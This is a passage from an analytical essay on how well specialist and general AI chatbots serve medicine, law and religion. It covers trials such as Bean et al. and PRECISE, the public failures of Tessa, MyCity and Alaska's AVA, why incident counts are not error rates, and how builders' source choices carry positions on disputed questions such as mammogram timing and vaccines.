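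The first drop in the table happened largely because people did not give the model enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant added more later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

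The second drop is larger. The number of people who named a relevant condition was only about half the number whose model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking correct conditions from the model's suggestions.

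In the formula, *e* was about 5% and at least 65.5% of final answers were wrong, so *d* was about 64% or more. If *d* stayed the same, a model that never made a mistake would reduce the share of wrong answers by only about two percentage points. A company would help the public far more by getting people to describe their symptoms fully and making sure they notice the most important possibility.

A specialist tool could do this, for instance by asking everyone with a headache how suddenly it started, much as UpToDate Expert AI prompts doctors for missing details. A general assistant with suitable instructions could do it too. The trial doesn't show which would do it better, because none of the three chatbots was built for medicine. The researchers chose Command R+ partly to represent models that search the internet, and its users did no better than the others, so searching for sources did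 not solve the problem.

These models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking questions and giving a clear recommendation. The participants were also acting, for £2.25, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. Bean and colleagues expect newer or medically fine-tuned models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

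Their other results support that caution. On MedQA questions that matched the scenarios, the models in several cases scored above 80% while the people using them scored below 20%. The team also tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient, which is cheaper. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a given scenario were unrelated to how real people had done on it. A company that tests a patient tool only on simulated patients could therefore miss most of the problem.

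### Specialist tools against no AI

Trials of specialist tools usually compare them with no AI. In *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to answer questions about four clinical cases using either Arkangel AI, which searches curated medical sources, or traditional searches. Specialists scored the answers without knowing which method each physician had used. The median score was 2.83 with the tool and 2.46 without it, and the physicians took about the same time with either method.

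However, only 71 of the 202 physicians who started the trial finished it. If those who found the tool annoying dropped out, the results would make it look better than it is. The advantage was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds. Even a clear advantage would not have shown whether ChatGPT could have done as well.

Therabot is a mental health chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts. In a trial published in 2025, the team randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. This is good evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, which is the realistic alternative for many people who can't find a therapist. However, the trial didn't compare Therabot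 with a general assistant.

But a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing yet, while the other group has a chatbot they can write to at any hour and a reason to expect improvement. A general assistant would provide both. To attribute the improvement to the expert-written training, the researchers would have needed a third group using a general assistant under the same conditions. Those conditions included staff who monitored the conversations and could step in. People using either kind of chatbot at home would not have that supervision.

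### The direct comparisons so far

At least one trial has randomly assigned doctors to a specialist tool or a general assistant. In PRECISE, run by the New York health system Montefiore, internal medicine doctors use either OpenEvidence or ChatGPT to solve cases based on real patients in a 90-minute video session. Scorers who don't know which tool a doctor used will grade the answers on diagnosis and treatment, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*.

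The design is right for the question, but the trial is small. It enrolled 41 of a planned 56 doctors, according to Tundra Space's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, a copy of the registry entry. It finished in December 2025, and the August 2026 entry gives no results. With about 20 doctors in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average scores were nearly one standard deviation apart, which is a very large effect for a choice between two AI tools. The registry lists the general model as GPT-4, which was already old when the trial began in July 2025. If the results favour OpenEvidence, they will be weak evidence that it is better than a current ChatGPT.

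Tundra Space's *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLM's in Clinical Practice* describes a study at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts that follows 20 trainee doctors who use OpenEvidence for questions that come up in their work. The trainee writes down a conclusion based on OpenEvidence, then checks a standard source such as PubMed or UpToDate and notes whether the conclusion changed. This protects the patient and records how often a second source corrects the first. Senior doctors then rate the conclusion based on OpenEvidence alone. If they rate it poorly, they look at the tool's output to decide whether it was wrong or the trainee misread it.

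That last step separates *e* from *d*, which few studies do. But the study doesn't randomise anyone, and it tests ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only on the prompts that trainees had written for OpenEvidence. The senior doctors compare the four outputs, so the study won't show what the trainees would have decided with a general assistant.

### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to a current specialist tool, a current general assistant with web search, or their usual sources without AI. It would also need a fourth arm that uses the specialist tool's base model without the tool's corpus, to avoid the problem that makes the law students' results hard to interpret. Only the company that makes the tool could easily provide that arm, so the trial would need the company to cooperate without controlling publication.

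The cases should not come from either tool's users, since drawing them from users probably influenced both of the conflicting studies of physicians' preferences. Some cases should fall outside the specialist tool's corpus, and some should be ones that a tool is known to get wrong, because researchers need enough wrong answers to measure how often users catch them. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which cases the tool was known to get wrong, and those cases would have to be fictional or safely in the past.

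The main outcome should be severe errors in people's final decisions, with harmful advice and harmful omissions counted separately. Researchers should also keep the tool's answer and the whole conversation to tell whether a bad decision began with the tool or the user. Satisfaction and speed are worth recording, but only as secondary outcomes.

Severe errors are uncommon, so the trial would have to be large. If 4% of decisions with one tool contained a severe error and 2% with the other, researchers would need about 1,140 decisions with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The NOHARM trial had 202 decisions per arm. Having each doctor use every tool in turn would reduce the number needed, as it did in the NOHARM trial, but doctors may carry over what they learn from one tool to the next case.

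Patients would need a separate trial, because results for doctors may not apply to people who don't know which symptoms matter. A hospital that pays for both kinds of tool could go further by randomising which one the doctors in each clinic can use each month, then comparing prescribing errors and unplanned return visits. This trial would be slower, and both products would probably change before it ended, so the hospital would have to record which version was running each day.

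## Failures of specialist tools in public use

A trial tests a tool as it stood at the time, and the result may no longer apply after an update. This happened with Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa did well in a randomised trial, but in May 2023 it was found to be giving weight-loss advice. New York City and the Alaska courts built narrow chatbots based on official material and had different problems.

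### Tessa

According to Gizmodo, behavioural health researchers and a company now called Cass created Tessa in 2018 with grant money. It was originally rule-based, meaning that people had written its messages in advance, as a course on body image, and the software chose which one to show next. Such a program can pick an unsuitable message or misread a reply, but it can't recommend a calorie deficit unless somebody has written that recommendation.

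When the advice came to light, NEDA's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, pointed to a trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. *Effectiveness of a Chatbot for Eating Disorders Prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) describes the trial, in which women at high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, but the benefit was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. As with Therabot, the chatbot was compared only with a waiting list.

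The chatbot that gave the weight-loss advice had changed since the trial. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023) attributes the advice to AI capabilities added later. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI in 2022, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that NEDA had never heard about it and would not have approved it. She also told TheWrap (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*) that the arrangement left “zero opportunity for generative programming”. The two sides disagree about the contract, but on either account the failure came from the new feature, which could write sentences that no clinician had seen.

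Sharon Maxwell, an activist, noticed the problem when she asked Tessa about weight loss. It recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day, according to Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*. It also suggested weekly weighing and skinfold calipers, although it warned against losing weight too fast. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, but it is ordinary for most dieters, so it could have passed an accuracy test written for the general public.

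A psychologist, Alexis Conason, also tried Tessa and got the same kind of advice as Maxwell, so producing that advice did not take an elaborate attack. NEDA had initially suspected sabotage. According to VentureBeat, Cass had reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by malicious actors or bots.

Maxwell posted about the advice on a Monday, and NEDA took Tessa offline the next day, according to The Washington Times (2023). If Rauws's date is right, the feature had already been running for at least five months. NEDA did not know about the change, so it could not have tested it. The charity was also closing its long-running helpline and promoting Tessa at the time, so fewer staff would have been available to hear complaints.

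NEDA offered Tessa under its own name, so it was responsible for knowing what the software could write, even though a vendor ran it. That would have required a contract under which NEDA had to approve any update, followed by a new round of testing. NEDA withdrew Tessa "until further notice", and the chatbot appears never to have returned.

### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about rules and regulations. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and The City, reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot's answers allowed taking a cut of workers' tips, refusing cash and turning away tenants who pay with housing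 vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

A city website is a reasonable source for the minimum wage, so a poor corpus probably doesn't explain that error. The search may have missed the right page, or the model may have ignored or misread it. Reporters could see only the answers, so they couldn't tell which of these happened. In each case, the tool should have abstained because it lacked support for its answer.

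The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. After the story appeared, a tenants' lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and got a flat no. Reporters then asked the same question twice, word for word, and both answers differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received. The city may have been changing the system that week, in which case users had no way to know which version had answered them.

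Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but kept the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). The first visible change was to the page's warning, which had said that the tool might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning called the chatbot a beta product and told people to check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Evidently, either the model's instructions did not include the warning or the model did not follow them.

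Warnings like these also leave the checking to the person least able to do it. A shop owner who asks whether the shop can refuse cash doesn't know the answer, and a confident reply on an official website gives them little reason to look further.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city government services in general, so the chatbot could give wrong answers on many more subjects. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found in December that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers.

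Budget pressure ended the project. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion gap, and a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city took it down by 4 February, more than 22 months after the first report of its errors. Mamdani has since faced calls both to expand the city's use of AI and to restrict it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

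The city's legal duty to people who relied on the chatbot was weaker than one might expect. At a panel in March 2024, before the errors became public, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about bereavement refunds. “That can't happen to government,” Kim said. A Canadian tribunal had just ordered the airline to compensate that customer, but New York courts rarely hold a city to mistaken advice from its own officials. An owner who kept the staff's tips in reliance on the chatbot's answer would probably still have had to pay them back.

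### The Alaska courts' probate assistant

Alaska's court system tested its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), before release. AVA answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. It covers one area of law in one state and uses the court's own pages as its sources, so it should have been among the easiest specialist tools to build. The team planned to finish in three months, but by January 2026 the project had been running for well over 15 months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

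AVA's corpus was unusually well organized. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how the developers turned the court's material into question-and-answer pairs, so that a user's question could match a stored question as well as a passage of text. But when they tested AVA with 91 sample questions, they found that it inferred incorrect legal principles, which could happen even when the court's information was correct.

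The model also went outside the approved material. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts, which helped fund the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations “regardless of the model”. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the team was comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and current ones may keep to approved sources more reliably. But the restriction to approved sources, which is supposed to be a specialist tool's main protection, failed in this case.

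Other problems were matters of tone. Early versions kept offering condolences, and grieving testers said they had heard enough of those already.

Checking the answers took up much of the staff's time. In one question from Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), someone whose father died without probate, and whose mother has now died too, asks whether the family must deal with the father's estate first. Somebody who knows Alaskan probate has to read each answer to a question like that, and read it again after every change to the model or its instructions. Running the software was cheap by comparison, at about 11 cents for 20 questions in one set-up. Runyon advises courts to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for building the knowledge base and reviewing answers, and 30% of another's for technical work.

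The team eventually decided that a list of 91 questions was too long and cut it to 16, according to NBC, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list mixed basic questions with complicated ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong. Using it is a sensible way to notice when an update breaks something, but the results give little information about the overall error rate. Error-free answers to 300 representative questions would put that rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The upper limit would be about 3% if there were 91 such answers, and about 17% if there were 16.

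In February 2025, Runyon described AVA as in its final testing phase. The court released it in January 2026 with a more modest goal than the original one, which was to reproduce the help that staff give at the court's self-help centre. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the team was not confident that a chatbot could do that, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

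The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* describes the tool released to the public. AVA explains probate procedures, identifies forms and links each answer to the court pages it is based on. It does not review documents, predict outcomes or tell people what to do in their case. Users must accept conditions before using it, and the court asks them to check its answers against the linked pages. The tool was still on the court system's website in May 2026.

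Marz had set a higher standard for AVA than for the court's other software because people would act on its answers and “could suffer harm”. The court was right to see preventing that harm as its own duty. A lawyer who files a false citation can face sanctions, but many people dealing with a parent's estate have no lawyer who could catch the mistake. Alaska's testers found the known errors before the public did, so the court came closest of the three operators to meeting that duty. Doing so delayed AVA by more than a year, and some of those people may have asked ChatGPT instead during that time.

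### What a stated purpose does in law

Medical-device law depends heavily on what a maker says a product is for. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, which can include software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers intent from evidence such as labels, advertising and design. Tessa's creators said it was meant to help prevent eating disorders, which appears to fit the definition. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk mental health software, so Tessa might not have needed clearance in practice.

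Clearance would have mattered because the maker of a cleared device generally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Adding generative answers to a scripted eating disorder programme looks like such a change. Device makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA.

US law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Tools for patients do not qualify. The exemption gives companies a legal reason to show their sources, in addition to the practical ones. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the restriction to professionals is in the statute.

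The European Union's Medical Device Regulation distinguishes specialist from general products even more plainly. It defines a device's intended purpose by the maker's label, instructions and promotional material, and according to its preamble, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. A company that sells a chatbot in France to tell people whether their chest pain needs an ambulance is selling a medical device, and an independent body will probably have to assess the chatbot before it goes on sale. A general assistant running on the same model can give the same person the same answer without counting as a medical device.

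General assistants lose this protection if their makers advertise them for diagnosis. This is presumably why OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it may also be why Wolters Kluwer calls UpToDate Expert AI "reference-only" in some countries. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to describe a product as less medical than its users think it is.

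Consumer law also holds companies to their claims. DoNotPay, an American company, advertised “the world's first robot lawyer”. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalised the order in February 2025. The maker of a general assistant has not advertised it as a lawyer, so equally bad legal advice from the assistant would not break that promise. Consumer law still applies to the claims the maker does make.

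None of this would have helped users of the three chatbots above very much. The FTC's powers mainly cover businesses. Cass is one, but NEDA is a charity, and the other two operators are a city and a court system. In Europe, new product liability rules explicitly cover software sold from 9 December 2026, and courts will consider foreseeable use as well as the maker's description. That could narrow the gap between specialist and general tools when a defect injures someone. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those caused by advice like MyCity's.

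### A general assistant and a question about salt

General assistants have also given dangerous advice about diet. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks.

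The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't establish exactly what advice it contained. When they asked GPT-3.5, an old model even then, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer was accurate for that use but dangerous for someone planning to eat it.

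Tessa should have had an advantage over ChatGPT. Everyone who opened it had come to an eating disorders charity, so its makers knew in advance that calorie targets were dangerous for its users. The new feature did not use that knowledge. ChatGPT had to work out from the conversation that the man was asking about food, or ask him.

Tessa's failure came to light because Maxwell published what the tool had written, and NEDA withdrew it within a day. The man's case emerged only because he became ill enough to go to hospital and his doctors asked what he had been eating. If he had just felt unwell and gone back to ordinary salt, probably nobody would have recorded it.

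### Why incident counts are not error rates

It's tempting to add up cases like these and see which kind of tool has more. But the number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = questions asked × share answered harmfully × chance that a harmful answer gets reported

Only the middle term describes the tool's safety, and outsiders rarely know the other two. The figures below are invented.

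| Invented example | Specialist tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 (1%) | 500,000 (0.5%) |
| Chance of a report | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Public reports | 10 | 50 |
| Reports per million questions | 100 | 0.5 |

The general assistant's answers are harmful half as often as the specialist tool's, but it looks five times as dangerous by the raw count of reports and 200 times as safe when that count is divided by the number of questions. Dividing by use doesn't solve the problem because the chance that a harmful answer is reported can differ so much between tools. A city chatbot has an official sponsor, a public budget and local reporters looking for mistakes, whereas most bad answers from a general assistant appear in private conversations that nobody else reads.

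Even the number of users can be uncertain. NEDA said in a statement in The Washington Times that more than 2,500 people had interacted with Tessa, while Thompson told VentureBeat the number was 5,289. Neither figure shows how many asked about losing weight, and outsiders couldn't tell how many received the harmful advice, so one incident could involve two bad conversations or several hundred.

Collections of incidents also mix very different events. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from press reports, includes NBC's article about Alaska's AVA, which describes errors that came up in testing before the tool's release. If researchers only counted entries, those errors would weigh against specialist tools as much as the faulty chatbot that New York left online for 22 months. The FDA warns that the reports in its device database can't be used alone to establish how often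 a problem occurs or to compare one device with another.

Measuring how often a tool fails requires a sample of conversations that includes the uneventful ones. Keith Porcaro, a Duke law professor, and a class of students reviewed 1,462 user sessions with a chatbot that Nevada's courts offer to people handling family law cases without a lawyer. According to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), about 46% of the answers were helpful and included a next step the user could take. Another 1%, or roughly 15 sessions, were harmful, meaning that the answers were wrong or misleading and could hurt someone who followed them. Press coverage might have turned up one of these or none, and it would have missed the many answers that were harmless but not much use.

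The British government also collected data on ordinary use of GOV.UK Chat before a full launch. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots, on matters such as tax, benefits and visas, and that the team measured accuracy, safety, speed and trust.

Accuracy rates can be compared only if they define accuracy the same way. Runyon reports that Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, had reached 99% accuracy in legal conversations, while the Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that a newer model had raised its accuracy from 70% to 90%. The two accounts describe events only weeks apart, so the figures probably reflect different measures or different stages of development. The difference between one error in 100 answers and one in ten is bigger than most differences between specialist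 and general tools in the blinded tests.

To compare the two kinds of tool in public use, the same reviewers would have to grade random samples of real conversations from both, on the same subject and with the same definition of harm. Alaska's court keeps transcripts of AVA's probate conversations and says it may let outside organisations audit them and publish a report. Only the company that runs a general assistant has its conversations, and it would first have to pick out the ones about probate.

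## When a tool carries its builder's view of a disputed question

Reviewers who grade real conversations need to know the right answer, but some questions have no agreed answer. On those questions, a specialist tool can cite every sentence correctly and still pass on the view of the company, church or charity that built it, because the builder chose the sources. A reader may not realise that someone else would have chosen different ones.

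### Settled facts, split experts and values

Researchers have looked many times for a link between childhood vaccines and autism and have not found one. The question is settled, and a tool that presents it as open misleads people.

On other questions, expert bodies look at much the same evidence and give different advice. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes substantial conflict between different organisations' guidelines, especially for patients with several illnesses. A tool that passes on only one body's advice leaves out this disagreement, even if the advice is sound.

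Evidence about pain relief is relevant to whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life, but it can't settle that question, because the answer also depends on values.

Expert consensus is the best guide most people have to the facts. A panel that has read all the trials is less likely to be wrong than a single study or a single doctor. But panels change their minds, as the US Preventive Services Task Force did on aspirin between 2016 and 2022. Panel members also tend to share training and professional interests, so their opinions may not be independent. And knowing the trials well gives an expert no special authority on how much a patient should mind a false alarm.

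### How a position gets in

The simplest way for a builder's view to enter a tool is through the choice of documents, because the tool can't retrieve views missing from its corpus. This can be unintentional. For example, OpenEvidence's references on cervical screening are mostly American, probably because the company started with American material.

A builder also decides which sources rank highest. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes an experimental tool for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), an illness on which official guidelines conflict. In 2021 NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, reversed its 2007 guidance by rejecting graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity. It also rejected cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as a primary treatment. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, found a short-term benefit from CBT in a trial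 that NICE also reviewed.

ARCagent scores each passage for how well it fits the question. Passages that Chen has labelled as conflicting normally lose 2 points. If the question matches a phrase listed for one of four known disputes and the retrieved sources disagree, those passages gain 1 point instead, and ARCagent tells the model to attribute each side. The design is careful, but Chen still decides which disputes count and when a patient hears about them.

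A builder can also instruct a model to follow one body's guidelines or to decline certain topics. A tool that won't discuss abortion withholds facts that some of its users need, even though declining looks neutral. A tool can also be more cautious about some kinds of care than others. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined patients' conversations with a health chatbot. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. The paper links this pattern to developers' incentives and notes that it may not match what the health system wants.

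Developers also have experts rate answers, and a model can learn the raters' habits along with their knowledge. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) count 23 specialists and subspecialists among the 29 physicians behind NOHARM's benchmark. A panel of family doctors might have rated some follow-up tests differently.

Finally, *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warns that commercial influence could lead AI systems to feature some sources of knowledge over others.

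### When to start having mammograms

Suppose a 44-year-old woman at average risk of breast cancer asks a medical tool whether she should have mammograms. Merck Manuals' *Recommendations for Breast Cancer Screening Mammography in Women With Average Risk* lists the advice of seven US organizations. The last column below shows how many mammograms a woman would have by the end of age 74 if she started at the recommended age and followed the advice exactly.

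| Body | Starting age | Interval | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology (ACR) | 40 | Every year | 35 |
| National Comprehensive Cancer Network | 40 | Every year | 35 |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | 40 | Every 1–2 years | 18–35 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 40 | Every 2 years | 18 |
| American Cancer Society | 45 | Every year to 54, then every 1–2 years | 20–30 |
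| American Academy of Family Physicians | 50 | Every 1–2 years | 13–25 |
| American College of Physicians (ACP) | 50 | Every 2 years | 13 |

The three bodies with later starting ages also allow for an earlier start, depending on a woman's risk and preferences.

If this woman used a tool based only on the ACR's guideline, she would read that she should have a mammogram every year and should have started four years ago. If the tool used only the ACP's guidance, as summarised by the Miami Herald, she would read that at her age the harms may outweigh the uncertain benefits and that she should decide with her doctor. Each tool could link every sentence to a current document from a respected body, so both answers would pass all the citation checks described earlier. The woman could not tell from either answer that the other existed.

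The Task Force and the ACP disagree even though they share much of their evidence. The Task Force lowered its starting age from 50 to 40 in 2024, based on rising rates of breast cancer in younger women and new modelling of benefits and harms, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The ACP used the systematic reviews behind that decision, along with work by Canadian and European bodies, and reaffirmed a starting age of 50 in April 2026.

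Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how to weigh benefits against harms such as false alarms and overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. The obstetricians' college accepts that yearly screening appears to lead to the fewest deaths but also leads to more callbacks and biopsies, as The Hospitalist reports. Suppose, using invented figures, everyone agreed that yearly screening prevents one more death per 1,000 women than screening every two years and causes 200 more false alarms. Whether the extra mammograms are worthwhile would still depend on how bad a false alarm is, and the woman might reasonably disagree with any of the committees.

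*New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward*, a statement from the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging, criticizes the ACP's guidance. The two groups write that the Task Force agrees that starting yearly screening at 40 saves the most lives. But the Task Force recommends screening every two years. A tool that retrieved only this statement could give the impression that the Task Force backs yearly mammograms, and cite a real source for it. Radiologists also earn money from mammograms, which is a good reason to read their argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

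Grading the sources, as OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade does, would help only a little, because two bodies that rely on the same reviews can still give different advice. Putting all seven guidelines in the corpus would help more, if each passage is clearly labeled. Without labels the model might blend them, and in SaFE-Scale even one mild distracting sentence raised the rate of high-risk errors.

A good answer for this woman could be short. It would tell her that the Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, radiologists recommend one every year, and the ACP would leave the choice to her and her doctor until 50. It would explain the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. It might also mention that the Task Force's recommendation expanded insurance coverage, since that could affect what she pays.

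### When an official source changes its position

Builders can avoid choosing between experts by treating an official source as final. For childhood vaccines in the United States, the obvious source used to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*, the system before 2025 had a committee of expert volunteers work with the CDC for one to two years before a vaccine received its licence. Representatives of paediatricians, family doctors and nurses also took part. It was therefore sensible for a developer in 2024 to rank the CDC's website above all other sources.

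In November 2025 the CDC replaced the statement on its vaccines and autism page that studies had shown no link with one that “studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism”, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), replied that since 1998 more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had looked for a link and clearly found none, Good Morning America reported. Studies can never rule out a possibility completely, so the CDC's new statement would also be true of a harmless product.

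The page also contradicted itself. KFF Health News reported that it kept the heading “Vaccines do not cause Autism”, but with an asterisk leading to a notice explaining why the phrase remained. Senator Bill Cassidy had said the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., agreed to leave such statements on the site. Other federal health pages on autism and vaccines were unchanged the next day, CBS News reported.

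A RAG system's answer from such a page depends on details that its users can't see. A system with a copy saved before the change will repeat the old, correct statement, while one that reads the live site may retrieve the new one. If the software splits the page into passages, the heading and the text that contradicts it may end up in different passages, and the answer will depend on which ranks higher. A check for working links to approved sites would find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

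Nobody appears to have tested whether any specialist medical tool passed on the CDC's new wording. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions to the US government's chatbot on subjects including autism and vaccines. It got some right and some wrong.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) now offers families its own immunization schedule, described in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026). *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reported that by July 2026 some paediatricians were steering parents away from the CDC's site and towards other authorities, including their own practices' websites. A developer could make the same switch by ranking the AAP first. That would fix the tool's answer about autism, but the tool would still rely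 on a single body, whatever that body published next.

A safer design would alert a person when two authorities that used to agree stop agreeing, so that the person could look at the reasons. Nearly all the evidence on whether vaccines cause autism is on one side, and the tool should report that. Experts may have more room to disagree about the best age for a particular dose, and there the tool should give both schedules.

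### Magisterium AI

Some builders state their tool's position openly. Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism, and its name refers to the Church's teaching authority. Longbeard, which makes it, states on the homepage that it is “building Catholic AI”. In April 2024 the tool drew on more than 5,700 official Church documents and over 2,300 works of Catholic theology and philosophy, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*. By July 2025 it drew on 27,000 documents, and Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025).

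Michael Baggot, a priest and professor in Rome, argues in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* that a tool limited to official Church documents is much less likely to mislead people with unreliable sources. This is a strong argument if the question is what the Church teaches about, say, in vitro fertilisation. The Church is the authority on its own teaching, and a web search could easily turn up a blogger who gets it wrong.

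The argument is weaker if someone asks whether in vitro fertilisation is wrong, because then the corpus supplies the values as well as the facts, though many Catholics would want that. But a couple who ask how often the treatment works need medical data, and a library of Church documents is a poor source of it. The tool would do best to present its answer to the moral question as Church teaching and decline to answer the medical one.

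Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, claims no authority for the software. “The AI is not the Magisterium,” he wrote in reply to critics, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. There seems to be no published audit of the tool's answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it represents Church teaching fairly, including on points where Catholic theologians disagree.

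### The AISafety.info chatbot

AISafety.info is a website run by specialists and volunteers who want future AI to be beneficial rather than catastrophic. Its chatbot, Stampy, uses RAG with a curated set of articles and blog posts about AI safety. The site's page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns users that the chatbot will sometimes make things up.

The corpus has included research papers and posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many writers worry about risks from AI. Posts needed a minimum score from readers' votes to be included. This keeps out a lot of bad writing, but it also lets a community that shares this worry decide which arguments get in. A good criticism that those readers disliked could be left out, although popular criticisms would be included.

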